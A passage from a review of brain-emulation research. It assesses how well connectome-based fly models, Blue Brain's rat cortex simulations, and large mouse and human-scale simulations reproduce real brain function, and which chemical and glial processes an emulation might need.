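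All cells of one type share a resting voltage and a time constant, which determines how quickly they respond. Synapses between the same two types also share a strength. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, whereas a network without the map would have well over a million. Lappalainen and colleagues used deep learning to adjust these numbers until the network, with the help of a small decoder, could estimate the motion in video clips. The decoder receives the network's activity at only one instant, so it can't detect motion on its own. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

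The trained networks nevertheless resembled the fly's visual system when Lappalainen and colleagues compared them with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more to brightening or to darkening. The median prediction of the ten best networks was right for all 32, and the best single network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 respond to motion in a particular direction and that the cells that send them input do not.

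Both the wiring and the training contributed to accurate predictions. Networks with the real wiring but random cell properties predicted the preferences for light and dark accurately, but predicted those for direction of motion poorly. Trained networks that included only which types of cell connect, without the cell-by-cell map, predicted activity poorly.

Giving all excitatory cells one set of properties and all inhibitory cells another worked no better than random properties. Yet the model by Shiu and colleagues does well with identical neurons, probably because its task is different. A circuit that detects motion has to compare signals that arrive at slightly different times, so each cell's response speed matters. Timing matters much less for predicting whether sugar eventually activates a motor neuron. The amount of detail a model needs may therefore vary between circuits in the same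 brain at the same level, as Koene suspected.

### Networks that share a connectome

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, but the networks didn't all reach the same solution. In a real fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion. The networks fell into three groups.

| Motion that T4c cells prefer | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward, as in the fly | 5.297 |
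| Downward | 5.316 |
| No preference | 5.357 |

Networks with these cells tuned exactly backwards performed only 0.4% worse on the task. They also had the wrong preferences for light and dark in Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c. It would be hard to tell from the networks' output alone which ones matched the fly. But measuring the direction that T4c prefers would be enough to rule out the wrong networks, which would also correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

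A loop of two neurons shows how this can happen. Each neuron excites the other and multiplies its input by the same number, a, before passing it on. After one trip around the loop, activity is a² times what it was. If a is 0.9, 12% of the activity is left after ten trips. If a is 1, the activity lasts indefinitely and the loop can serve as a memory. If a is 1.1, the activity grows to nearly seven times its starting value after ten trips. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. But if a researcher records one neuron and finds that its activity falls to 81% of its previous value on every trip, she can infer that a is 0.9 and work out what the other neuron is doing without recording it.

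Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, study this problem in larger networks. One simulated network, the teacher, takes the place of a real brain. A second network, the student, has the teacher's connectome but not its cell properties, and learns to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons. Because the teacher is simulated, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar can check the student's predictions for all the teacher's other neurons. They based two of the teachers on real fly wiring, one from the larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult's system for tracking which way its head points.

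According to the abstract of *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a fuller paper on the work, a connectome often doesn't determine a network's activity, even when the network has to perform a particular task. Recording a small number of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity has (its dimensionality), not on its number of neurons. Without the connectome, the student network couldn't infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The theory also identifies which neurons are most useful to record.

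This is encouraging for larger brains, where nobody can record every cell. But the student lacks only the values of the teacher's cell properties. A real fly also has neuropeptides, gap junctions and changing internal states, which the student's equations may be unable to represent. A model fitted to recordings of a few neurons might then match those neurons but be wrong about the rest.

### Eon's fly and the claim of an upload

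Eon Systems' embodied fly combines both kinds of brain model. The visual model sends activity into the integrate-and-fire model, which selects the fly's actions. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon names the few output cells that steer the body and describes what each controls.

| Behaviour | What the brain model determines | What other software determines |
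|---|---|---|
| Walking | Forward speed, through the neuron oDN1 | How the legs step and stay coordinated |
| Turning | Direction, through DNa01 and DNa02 | How the legs carry out the turn |
| Grooming | When to start, through aDN1 | How the forelegs brush the antennae |
| Feeding | When to start, through MN9 | How the feeding movement looks |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and some of them recruit many others. Eon compares its shortcut to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating combustion in the engine. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict where the fly goes. But an emulation of the fly's nervous system would have to include the nerve cord, which the model doesn't have.

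The brain model exchanges information with the body every 15 milliseconds. A signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, so it can pass through about eight neurons before the model receives an update on the body's movement. Eon admits that this exchange may be too slow for some behaviours. Shiu and colleagues' brain model had reproduced the routes from taste to feeding and from touch to grooming before it was connected to a body. The video showed these results but provided little new evidence that they were correct.

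The publicity claimed much more. Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) reported that scientists had uploaded a fly's brain, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. It also noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which was largely published work, but not for the new part that connects the model to the body.

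Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, stood by the claim of an upload in an article carried by TechYes, but conceded that the fly is not a perfect replica. He also said it is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. The claim about seeing is hard to reconcile with the company's technical post, which describes the visual activity as "somewhat 'decorative'".

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, told the company not to announce that it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he calls this his "most important (unheeded) advice". According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists objected more strongly after seeing the technical details, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. That accusation fits the early announcements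 better than the more cautious technical post.

### Which part produces the behaviour

Scrambling the brain model's wiring and running the fly again would help show what the model contributes. Eon's post reports no such test, but we can guess part of the result from the shuffled networks of Shiu and colleagues. Sugar would rarely activate MN9, so the fly would probably fail to eat, which suggests that the wiring largely determines when it eats. If some activity still reached oDN1, the fly might walk as smoothly as before, because the walking controllers coordinate its legs with almost no contribution from the wiring.

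The digital sphinx, in which a worm's connectome helps to control a fly's body, supports a similar point about walking. However, Brunton and colleagues didn't test their claim that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's connectome. In August 2026 eLife published the preprint with its reviews, and the first reviewer asked for a control with either a random network or shuffled worm wiring. The result isn't obvious, because Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Connectomes inform function* that biological wiring gives networks with arbitrary weights distinct advantages.

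Two reviewers also questioned whether the sphinx is as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues say. Worms crawl and flies walk with rhythmic movements, so the trained network might be using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their simulated worm neurons to signals returning from the stepping legs. A randomly wired control would help settle this, since it would receive the same signals but lack the worm's circuits. One of these reviewers suspected that behaviours such as visual navigation would be harder to get from the wrong brain, which would make smooth walking an especially poor test.

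The same reviewer asked how anyone could have detected the problem if the model had contained a fly's brain and realistic sensory feedback. Using a worm's brain is obviously absurd, but a model with a fly's brain might produce a walk that looks just as good and still be wrong inside. As with the worm models, the best test is probably to intervene on the same cell in the model and in the living animal, as Shiu and colleagues did.

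The first reviewer agreed with the criticism of Eon's publicity but thought it should extend to academic work. Any model with many adjustable parameters can fit behaviour for the wrong reasons, whether or not it was fitted by reinforcement learning. Lappalainen and colleagues' backwards-tuned networks, for example, had the right wiring and performed the task nearly as well as the others.

### The connections between brain and body

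Fly researchers now have some of the wiring that Eon's model lacks. In June 2026 Nature published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain and nerve cord that identifies the muscles and organs their cells connect to. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes how the team simulated signals passing through the network to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. The neurons that control a body part usually receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops and may combine them into behaviours such as walking or escape.

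Central regions of the brain only weakly influence the loops. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist on the team, thinks that local loops probably drive most actions and that these regions may act more as supervisors. If she is right, Eon replaced the part of the nervous system that drives most of the fly's actions. A better brain model could not make up for this, but a model of the nerve cord might. In a 2025 preprint, some of the researchers behind the digital sphinx reported using connectome simulations to identify a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking, so a model may be able to produce a gait without training on recordings of flies.

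However, the estimates of influence come from anatomy, so they have the same limits as other predictions from a connectome. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that anatomy may sometimes fail to predict how a circuit behaves. Researchers have already found such mismatches in flies and worms. A weak anatomical influence might also matter a great deal if it arrives at the right moment or changes how a loop responds to other inputs.

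### The success criteria

In Sandberg and Bostrom's hierarchy, FlyWire comes close to a complete scan of the brain (level 1b), and its cell types and predicted transmitters take it partway to a brain database (level 2). None of the fly models is yet a functional brain emulation (level 3). Shiu and colleagues' model has neither sleep nor wakefulness, since its neurons do nothing until somebody stimulates them. Lappalainen and colleagues' model covers only part of the visual system. Attaching a body doesn't bring either model closer to level 3, because the criterion for that level concerns brain activity.

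The models do reproduce which cells matter in a few short routes from sensation to action, and many response properties of the motion-detecting circuits. Neurons without branches or ion channels can be enough for this. That is encouraging for level 4, but we can infer little from it about whether the same neurons would be enough for learning, hunger or sleep, which the models largely leave out.

Bayes' rule shows why a convincing walk adds so little to this evidence. Let M be the hypothesis that a model reproduces the fly's own mechanism, and E the evidence we observe:

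odds of M after E = odds of M before E × P(E if M is true) / P(E if M is false)

Suppose that training on recordings of real flies produces a realistic walk 95% of the time, whatever brain model is attached. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so watching the simulated fly walk shouldn't change our opinion of the brain model. A prediction like the one about Ir94e neurons is different, because a wrong model could easily have got it wrong. If a model with the right circuit had an 80% chance of predicting the result and a model with the wrong circuit had a 30% chance, success would multiply the odds that the circuit is right by about 2.7. Three independent successes of this kind would multiply them by about 19. (These probabilities are only illustrative.)

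## Detailed neurons on estimated wiring: the Blue Brain Project and mammalian cortex

Models of mammalian cortex have roughly the opposite strengths of the fly models. Their neurons can have branches and ion channels, but nobody has a complete map of how the neurons connect. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons, and proofreaders are checking only a small fraction of them. Modelling more cortex than that requires estimating the wiring.

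The Blue Brain Project was the best-known attempt to simulate mammalian cortex with detailed neurons and estimated wiring. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) started it with IBM in 2005, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram directed it. He planned to measure the parts of a small block of rat cortex, assemble them in software, and see whether the result behaved like real tissue.

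### Building a block of rat cortex

Markram, Muller and colleagues published the first full version ten years later in *Cell*, as *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). They modelled about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of the area that receives touch signals from the hind leg in two-week-old rats.

The researchers recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue and stained them. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. Drawing partly on the literature, they distinguished 55 types. Software repaired the tracings and made varied copies, because the team had only about a thousand shapes for 31,000 cells. For three rare types that nobody had traced, the modellers used the same kind of cell from a neighbouring layer.

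The recordings showed how each type of cell fires when it receives current, but not how many ion channels of each kind it has along its branches. A search program therefore adjusted the channel densities until the model cells fired like the recorded ones. This is a level 5 model because it uses Hodgkin-Huxley-style equations, but many of the numbers in those equations are estimates. As the lobster circuits showed, quite different settings can produce nearly the same electrical behaviour.

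To wire the cells together, the modellers placed them in a virtual block at the densities measured for each layer. Software then found the places where one cell's axon (its output fibre) came close to another cell's dendrites (its input branches). According to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, further rules narrowed these contacts down to fit biological data, such as the usual number of synapses per connection. About 37 million synapses remained, in 8 million connections:

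37 million ÷ 8 million ≈ 4.6 synapses per connection

8 million ÷ 31,000² ≈ 0.8% of possible connections

These averages are realistic, but no rat is known to have the model's particular connections. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link between Structure and Function* used versions of the block based on the layer heights and cell densities of five different animals, but the modellers hadn't mapped the wiring of any of them.

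Inferring synapses from closeness is also risky. In a 2015 electron microscope study of a tiny piece of mouse cortex, Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues found that closeness alone was not enough to predict which cells connect. Blue Brain's rules used more than closeness, but they could still miss a cell's preference for certain partners.

### What emerged, and what did not

Markram and colleagues report that the model reproduced a range of experiments in slices and in living animals "without parameter tuning". They had fitted the cells and synapses beforehand, but they didn't adjust the network to get these results. For example, the cells could fire together in waves or independently, and the network switched sharply between the two depending on conditions such as the calcium level around the cells. Some model neurons followed the activity of the neurons around them and others fired largely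 independently, as neurons in live animals do.

This is evidence that the estimated wiring captured something about cortex, because nobody had built those patterns in. The evidence is limited, though, because many networks with a reasonable balance of excitation and inhibition can switch between synchronous and independent firing.

The 2015 model had no long-term learning, neuromodulators or glial cells, so other features of cortex that depend on them could not emerge. Its activity was also less lifelike than that of a later model, according to the Blue Brain researchers who compared the later model with recordings from live animals.

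### A larger model that began in silence

The new model covers eight neighbouring parts of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as about 140 times larger than its predecessor. But it draws on 1,017 traced cells, hardly more than before, so each traced shape is used for about 4,100 neurons on average, with some variation. Where the right data didn't exist, the modellers used mouse data for rats, adult data for young animals, and data from the whisker or hind-leg area for the whole region.

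The model showed no activity when it was first run. Cortical neurons get much of their excitation from other parts of the brain, which the model doesn't include. Isbister and colleagues estimated that for every synapse in the full model, two more were missing. In a smaller, seven-column version, seven were missing for every one present, or nearly 90% of the total.

They made up for this by adding a fluctuating input to each cell body. Its strength g drifts at random but keeps returning to an average:

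dg/dt = −(g − μ)/τ + random fluctuations of size σ

Here μ is the average input, τ determines how quickly the input returns to that average, and σ sets the amount of noise. Giving every neuron the same settings left some groups of cells silent and others highly active, or sent the whole network into bursts. The modellers therefore fitted ten numbers, nine for the strength of the input to different groups of cells and one for the noise.

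They chose these numbers to give each layer a realistic firing rate, so the firing rates can't count as successful predictions. But the fitting was not arbitrary, because groups of cells that needed more input also tended to have more missing synapses, a relationship that nobody had imposed.

Better evidence comes from the details of the activity. As in live animals, most of the model's neurons fired less than once a second and a few fired much more. The modellers also stimulated the network with spike patterns recorded from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, while animals used their whiskers. Each layer of the model responded within milliseconds of the correct time. Isbister and colleagues recreated five published experiments, but two of these, apparently including the whisker recordings, were also used to calibrate the model. The other three are therefore stronger tests.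 They involved simulating lesions and the activation of chosen cells with light, which can reveal errors that don't show up in ordinary activity. One of the three concerned visual contrast. Because the model is of touch cortex, that experiment tested general features of cortex rather than the workings of this area.

The researchers also tested how much their wiring rule mattered. Electron microscope images of mouse cortex had shown that some inhibitory neurons connect preferentially to certain targets, such as the region around a cell body or other inhibitory cells. When the researchers added these preferences, which the original wiring lacked, inhibitory cells received more inhibition and needed more outside input to reach their usual firing rates. Excitatory cells in the upper layers responded more strongly to a stimulus, while those in the deeper layers responded less strongly.

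So two different wiring diagrams can both give the right average firing rates if the modellers can adjust an input that nobody has measured. The averages alone therefore can't show which diagram is better. The responses to a stimulus differ, and would be a useful way to choose between them.

EPFL ended the Blue Brain Project in December 2024, before the eLife version of this paper came out. The project had not simulated a whole brain at this level of detail, but Isbister and colleagues made their software and a seven-column piece of the model public. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes a study of 211,712 neurons in that piece. In 2025 a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, began offering the project's models and software online.

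### Markram's promises and the Human Brain Project

Markram had promised much more. In a 2008 profile in Seed magazine, he described consciousness as an exchange of information among trillions of brain cells. If somebody could model that information precisely, he said, "I don't know why you wouldn't be able to generate a conscious mind." At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said of building a human brain, "We can do it within 10 years", and joked that if his team succeeded, a hologram would give the next talk.

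The ten years passed without a simulated human brain. The missed deadline does not affect his view of consciousness, which depends on whether modelling the brain's information precisely would be enough for a mind. No model has yet come close to that precision, so his view remains untested.

Markram was much less generous about other people's claims. In 2009 IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.617 billion neurons according to *Digital Twin Brain*. That November, he called the announcement a hoax in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer, partly because the model used point neurons. He was right that the number of neurons doesn't make a model a cat's brain, but by the same reasoning, giving neurons branches and ion channels doesn't make a model a rat's brain if the connections between them are wrong.

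His ambitions grew into the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which later gathered over 800 signatures. A recent decision to drop much of the research on cognition from the core programme had helped provoke it. They wrote that the project was "not on course", criticised its narrow approach and its management, and asked for an independent review. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, told the Guardian that the goal of a large-scale human brain simulation was "radically premature".

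The project's leaders replied that simulating the human brain was a long-term target, and that the benefits would come from the technology they developed on the way. This is a reasonable defence of spending money on databases and computers, but it doesn't answer Dayan's objection that neuroscientists knew too little to build the simulation. In its March 2015 report, a mediation panel agreed with many of the criticisms. The project replaced its three-man executive, which included Markram, and concentrated more on shared research infrastructure until it ended in 2023.

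In their *Cell* paper that October, Markram and colleagues gave a better answer to the objection about missing knowledge. They argued that biological measurements constrain one another, so a model can predict many values that nobody has measured. For instance, we can estimate the number of synapses from the cells' shapes, their density and the usual number of synapses per connection, without tracing every synapse. They also doubted that experiments alone would ever supply enough data.

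The 2015 results partly support them on averages. But measurements can constrain the average number of connections between two types of cell without showing which individual cells connect. That information may not matter for the overall rhythm of a piece of cortex, but a memory could depend on it entirely. Much of the dispute was therefore about what the simulation was for. A statistical reconstruction can be useful for studying how cortex works in general even if it would be a very poor copy of a particular brain.

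### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer has the same strengths and weaknesses on a larger scale. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025), an announcement by the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, describes a network of almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions. The data came from two Allen Institute collections, one on cell types and one on connections between parts of the mouse brain. No cell-by-cell map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the model's individual connections have to be estimates.

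Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, says each neuron has hundreds of compartments. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the makers of the simulation software, describes the neurons as "perisomatic". In the Allen Institute's models of this kind, the active ion channels are around the cell body and the branches conduct voltage passively. Real dendrites have active channels that can amplify signals or produce local spikes, so the number of compartments makes the neurons sound somewhat more realistic than they are.

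The run took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, a speed Arkhipov told GeekWire was impressive for such a detailed model. He also said the model lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, among other things. The animation in the Allen Institute's version of the announcement shows the cortex in a resting state. Both the university and GeekWire describe a computing achievement, and neither reports a comparison with recordings from live mice.

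Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, said in the announcement that "God is in the details", but called the simulation only a first step. He may be right about the details. A fast simulator lets researchers test how much each one matters, which they couldn't do if every run took months, but they will need recordings to compare the results with.

### Human brains with simplified neurons

At the scale of a human brain, modellers have had to use point neurons. One early approach was to simulate only part of the brain. *CORTEX* (2024) mentions a human-scale model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which is most of the neurons a person has. (The cerebellum is small, but its neurons are tiny and tightly packed.)

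*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons. The researchers compared it with a living person, which is more interesting than its size. They scanned the brain of the paper's corresponding author and, as in the *CerebroSim* run, used the scans to set how many neurons each voxel, or small block of tissue, received and how strongly the voxels connected. The scans can't show single synapses or which way signals travel along a fibre.

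Lu and colleagues then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model matched the man's functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. When he was resting, the average correlation between the real and simulated signals reached 0.93. This mostly shows that the fitting worked, because the researchers compared the model with the same signals they had used to fit it.

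Functional MRI is also a poor test of individual neurons. The model spreads about 16.3 billion cortical neurons over 19,570 voxels:

16.3 billion ÷ 19,570 ≈ 830,000 neurons per voxel

Each signal combines the activity of all these cells, and a huge number of spike patterns could produce it. Lu and colleagues fitted the model using a network of only 200 million neurons, with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks built from the same statistics gave very similar signals. The match therefore provides almost no evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons make the model better.

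In a harder test, the man looked at a picture in each of 30 trials and rated how pleasant it was. The researchers had no realistic model of how the eye and visual system would encode the pictures, so instead of giving the pictures to the brain model, they adjusted the input to one of its visual regions until that region's activity matched his scan. They then watched how the activity spread. The model's activity correlated with his at over 0.98 in the input region, where they had fitted it, but at only 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

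They also predicted his ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575. Squaring this gives 0.33, so the predictions account for about a third of the variation in his ratings. But activity from his own visual cortex drove the model and may already have contained information about how much he liked the picture. The researchers could find out what the other billions of neurons contributed by comparing these predictions with ones based on the visual region alone.

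The newer and larger *CerebroSim*, with its 100 trillion synapses, is less closely tied to any real brain's activity. Feng and colleagues drew the strengths and delays of its synapses from bell curves. They left out learning because there wasn't enough evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Besides speed and memory use, they report the spikes of 5,638 neurons under two settings, one meant to represent a normal brain and the other epilepsy. The epileptic network fires more irregularly, as they expected, but they don't compare either pattern with recordings from patients. They show that running such models is now practical, but it's much less certain that the models are useful for studying brain disorders, as they claim.

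### Detail without fidelity

A model's level of detail is the smallest kind of part it represents. Its functional fidelity is how closely its states and responses, including responses to interventions, match those of the brain it copies. More detail doesn't necessarily bring more fidelity, because each extra detail adds numbers that somebody has to measure or guess.

Suppose the errors in a model are independent of one another. One comes from what the model leaves out, and the rest come from k guessed values:

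total error² = (error from omissions)² + k × (error per guess)²

Suppose a simple model has an omission error of 3 and one guessed value that adds an error of 1. Its total error is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. A detailed model has an omission error of only 1 but needs 20 guessed values, each adding an error of 1, so its total error is higher, at √(1 + 20), or about 4.6. If better experiments halve the error in every guess, the total falls to about 2.4 for the detailed model and about 3.0 for the simple one, making the detailed model more accurate.

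Real errors are messier than those in this example, and fitting can make some of them cancel out. But the example shows why modellers must consider how good their data are when they choose a level of detail. The fly model with identical point neurons correctly predicted the effects of activating many specific cells because its wiring map was good and the questions were fairly simple. A network of highly detailed rat neurons could fail a similar test if it connected the wrong cells.

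The table shows where the cortical and human-scale models get their information and what their makers have checked.

| Model | Measured in real brains | Estimated | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram and colleagues | Shapes, firing patterns and densities of rat cells | Channel densities, individual connections | Activity in slices and live animals |
| Isbister and colleagues | Similar data, partly from other species and ages | The same, and input from the rest of the brain | Activity and interventions in live animals |
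| Fugaku mouse cortex | Types of mouse cell, connections between regions | Individual connections | Mainly computing performance |
| Lu and colleagues | One man's brain scans | Synapses, and the direction of long connections | His brain scans and picture ratings |
| Feng and colleagues | Grey matter and fibre bundles in brain scans | Individual synapses, their strengths and delays | Mainly computing performance |

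None of these models qualifies as a minimal brain emulation, because that requires an accurate connectome. The rodent models simulate neurons in more detail than the required point neurons, but their connectivity isn't accurate enough and they cover too little of the brain. The human-scale models include enough neurons, but their wiring is mostly random below the scale of a voxel.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, the Blue Brain models are closest to a parts list (level 1a), though they have the unusual advantage of running the parts together. Isbister and colleagues' model also shows some of the activity that a functional brain emulation (level 3) would need, but only in a piece of cortex. The Fugaku model covers the whole mouse cortex, which contains only about 10 million of the animal's 70 million neurons. The model by Lu and colleagues includes the whole brain and matches one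 person's resting activity at a coarse scale. This is weak evidence that the model is close to level 3, because a model can fit a blood-oxygen signal without its spikes resembling those of a resting brain.

It is probably not on the way to level 5, an individual brain emulation, even though it is based on one man's scans. Level 5 requires most of the person's memories and skills, which probably depend on particular synapses. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, and each has a 10% chance of connecting to each of the others. There are 9,900 possible connections, so two networks built by this rule will have about 990 each, but on average they will share only 99. They are statistically alike but differ in nine tenths of their connections. If one of them were a copy of your brain tissue and contained a memory, there would be no reason to expect the memory in the other.

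A generic piece of cortex is not an emulation of any particular animal. Its cells are modelled on those of many rats and its wiring is estimated rather than copied from any rat, so there is no original whose next state it could be expected to reach. Level 4, a species generic emulation, doesn't require an individual's memories, but it requires the full range of behaviour typical of the species. A piece of touch cortex without a leg to sense or muscles to control can't meet that standard either, however accurate its neurons are. Its input from the rest of the brain is random noise, whereas a living rat's sensations change with every step it takes.

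Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, starting with worms, fish larvae and flies. Researchers could then find out which details are essential before attempting a mammal. The Allen Institute estimated in May 2026 that emulations of a whole zebrafish or fruit-fly brain could be three to eight years away, and that a human brain emulation was probably a few decades away.

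## Chemistry, glial cells and molecules below the level of spikes

The cortex models leave out neuromodulators, glial cells and most of the chemistry inside neurons. Whether this matters depends on what each of these does in the brain.

Some processes only keep the cell alive, such as burning sugar for energy or repairing the membrane. Model neurons don't need energy or repairs, so an emulation can leave these processes out as long as they work normally in the original brain (unless, as some philosophers argue, metabolism is itself a condition of having a mind). Other processes set a value that hardly changes, such as the number of potassium channels in a stretch of membrane. Once someone has measured that value, the model can treat it as a constant. Only the processes that carry information from moment to moment, as spikes do, have to run continuously in the simulation.

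The same process can count as a constant in a short run and as a changing quantity in a long one. Suppose a change in gene activity gradually moves a cell's number of channels to a new level, with a time constant τ. After a time T, the share of the change that has happened is

1 − e^(−T/τ)

If τ is ten days, the channels complete 0.4% of the change in an hour and 95% in a month. A modeller could ignore the change in an hour-long test but not in an emulation meant to run for years. Sandberg and Bostrom reason similarly about the growth of new neurons in adult brains, which takes more than a week. They think a model that only has to work for a few days could probably leave it out.

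In 2008 they gave informal estimates of which extra processes an emulation would need. This table shows most of them.

| Process | Needed? | What a model must add | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in a synapse after repeated use | Very likely | Extra variables for each synapse | Minor |
| Undiscovered transmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | More of what models already have | Minor |
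| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | More of what models already have | Minor |
| Diffusion of signals between cells | Somewhat likely | Diffusion and the fine geometry of the tissue | Medium |
| Chemistry of the rest of the body | Somewhat likely | A model of metabolism | Medium |
| New neurons and changing branches | Somewhat likely | Cell growth and mechanics | Medium |
| Glial cells | Possible | More compartments, probably on a slower timescale | Minor |
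| Electric fields between neurons | Possible | A fairly fine-grained simulation of the fields | Medium |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | A quantum computer and new scanning methods | Profound |

The last column is most useful as a guide to programming and computing. Adding an undiscovered neuromodulator to a program may be a minor change, but someone must first discover it and measure its effects, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a sizeable challenge.

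### Neuromodulators and diffusion

Neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness, so Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation would probably have to include all their interactions. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of about 10 major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. They had not found a matching chemical for some receptors in the human genome, and one estimate based on these receptors suggested that around 50 transmitters remained undiscovered. But counting receptors can miss signals, such as the protons that roundworms use in their defecation rhythm.

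Some chemicals drift beyond the synapse through the gaps between cells, which are about 20 nanometres wide on average and make up a fifth of the brain's volume. According to simulations cited in the roadmap, cells up to 20 micrometres away can detect dopamine from a single release, and the dopamine has a half-life of about 100 milliseconds. Nitric oxide, which the roadmap misprints as "nitrous oxide", passes easily through membranes and can reach 100 to 200 micrometres. Both distances come from research published before 2008.

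The difference in range is larger than it looks. At the density of mouse visual cortex, a sphere with a radius of 20 micrometres contains about four cell bodies, while one with a radius of 0.2 millimetres contains about 4,000. (The branches of many more cells pass through both.)

A model doesn't have to track each drifting molecule. It could divide the tissue into small blocks and give each block a concentration, c, for every neuromodulator:

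dc/dt = −c/τ + r(t) + exchange with neighbouring blocks

Here r(t) is the rate of release and τ determines how fast the chemical disappears. With a half-life of 100 milliseconds, only 3% of a burst of dopamine is left after half a second. If the release is steady and the same everywhere, c settles at rτ, and the modeller can build the chemical's effect into the neurons' settings. If dopamine comes in short bursts after unexpected rewards, its level carries information, and the model has to keep updating it.

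The cost depends on the size of the blocks. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 billion cubes that are 0.1 millimetres wide. Storing 200 concentrations in each, at eight bytes per number, takes

1.4 × 10⁹ × 200 × 8 bytes ≈ 2 terabytes

Cubes 10 micrometres wide would need a thousand times as much, about 2,200 terabytes. That is still just over a quarter of the 8,000 terabytes in the 2008 estimate for a level 4 model.

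Larger blocks may be good enough for nitric oxide, but they could be too coarse for some kinds of learning. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which strengthening one synapse made it easier to strengthen others within about 10 micrometres for the next ten minutes. They suggest a diffusing signal might be responsible. A model with blocks 100 micrometres wide would spread this effect over far too many synapses and might learn the wrong things.

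Storing chemical concentrations is much easier than measuring them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracking neuromodulators across a brain is even harder than recording its neurons. Ordinary electron microscope images show very little about which receptors a cell has. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it can label particular proteins at the same time. It could show where the receptors are, but the tissue is dead, so researchers would still have to work out from living brains how much of each chemical is released and when. Given the experiments on worm neuropeptides, they can't safely assume that such signals are only a slow background.

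The rest of the body sends chemical signals too, including hormones and nutrients. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small metabolic compounds, and that the levels of most of them change over seconds or longer. They expect a model of this chemistry to be complicated but to need much less computing power than a model of the brain. It might determine whether an emulated person ever felt hungry or thirsty.

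### Glial cells and electric fields

Glial cells help regulate the local supply of energy and oxygen, which a model may not need to copy. Some also wrap nerve fibres in myelin, a fatty layer that makes spikes travel faster. A modeller can represent the myelin by giving each connection the right delay, although that delay would have to change if learning altered the myelin.

Glial cells may also process information. Waves of calcium spread through networks of them, and the cells can excite or inhibit nearby neurons by releasing transmitters. Neuromodulators in turn change the calcium levels inside glial cells. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if this signalling is important and fine-grained, an emulation would have to include glial cells in the same way as neurons and would need at least ten times as much storage.

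The amount of computation would rise less, because glial calcium changes over seconds. If a model updates its neurons a thousand times a second but its glial cells only ten times, each glial variable takes 1% as many updates as a neuronal one, so even ten times as many variables would add only 10% to the number of updates. If a glial cell merely responds to the average activity around it, one slow variable for each small region could replace a detailed model of the cell. That would fail if different branches of the same cell sent different signals to different synapses.

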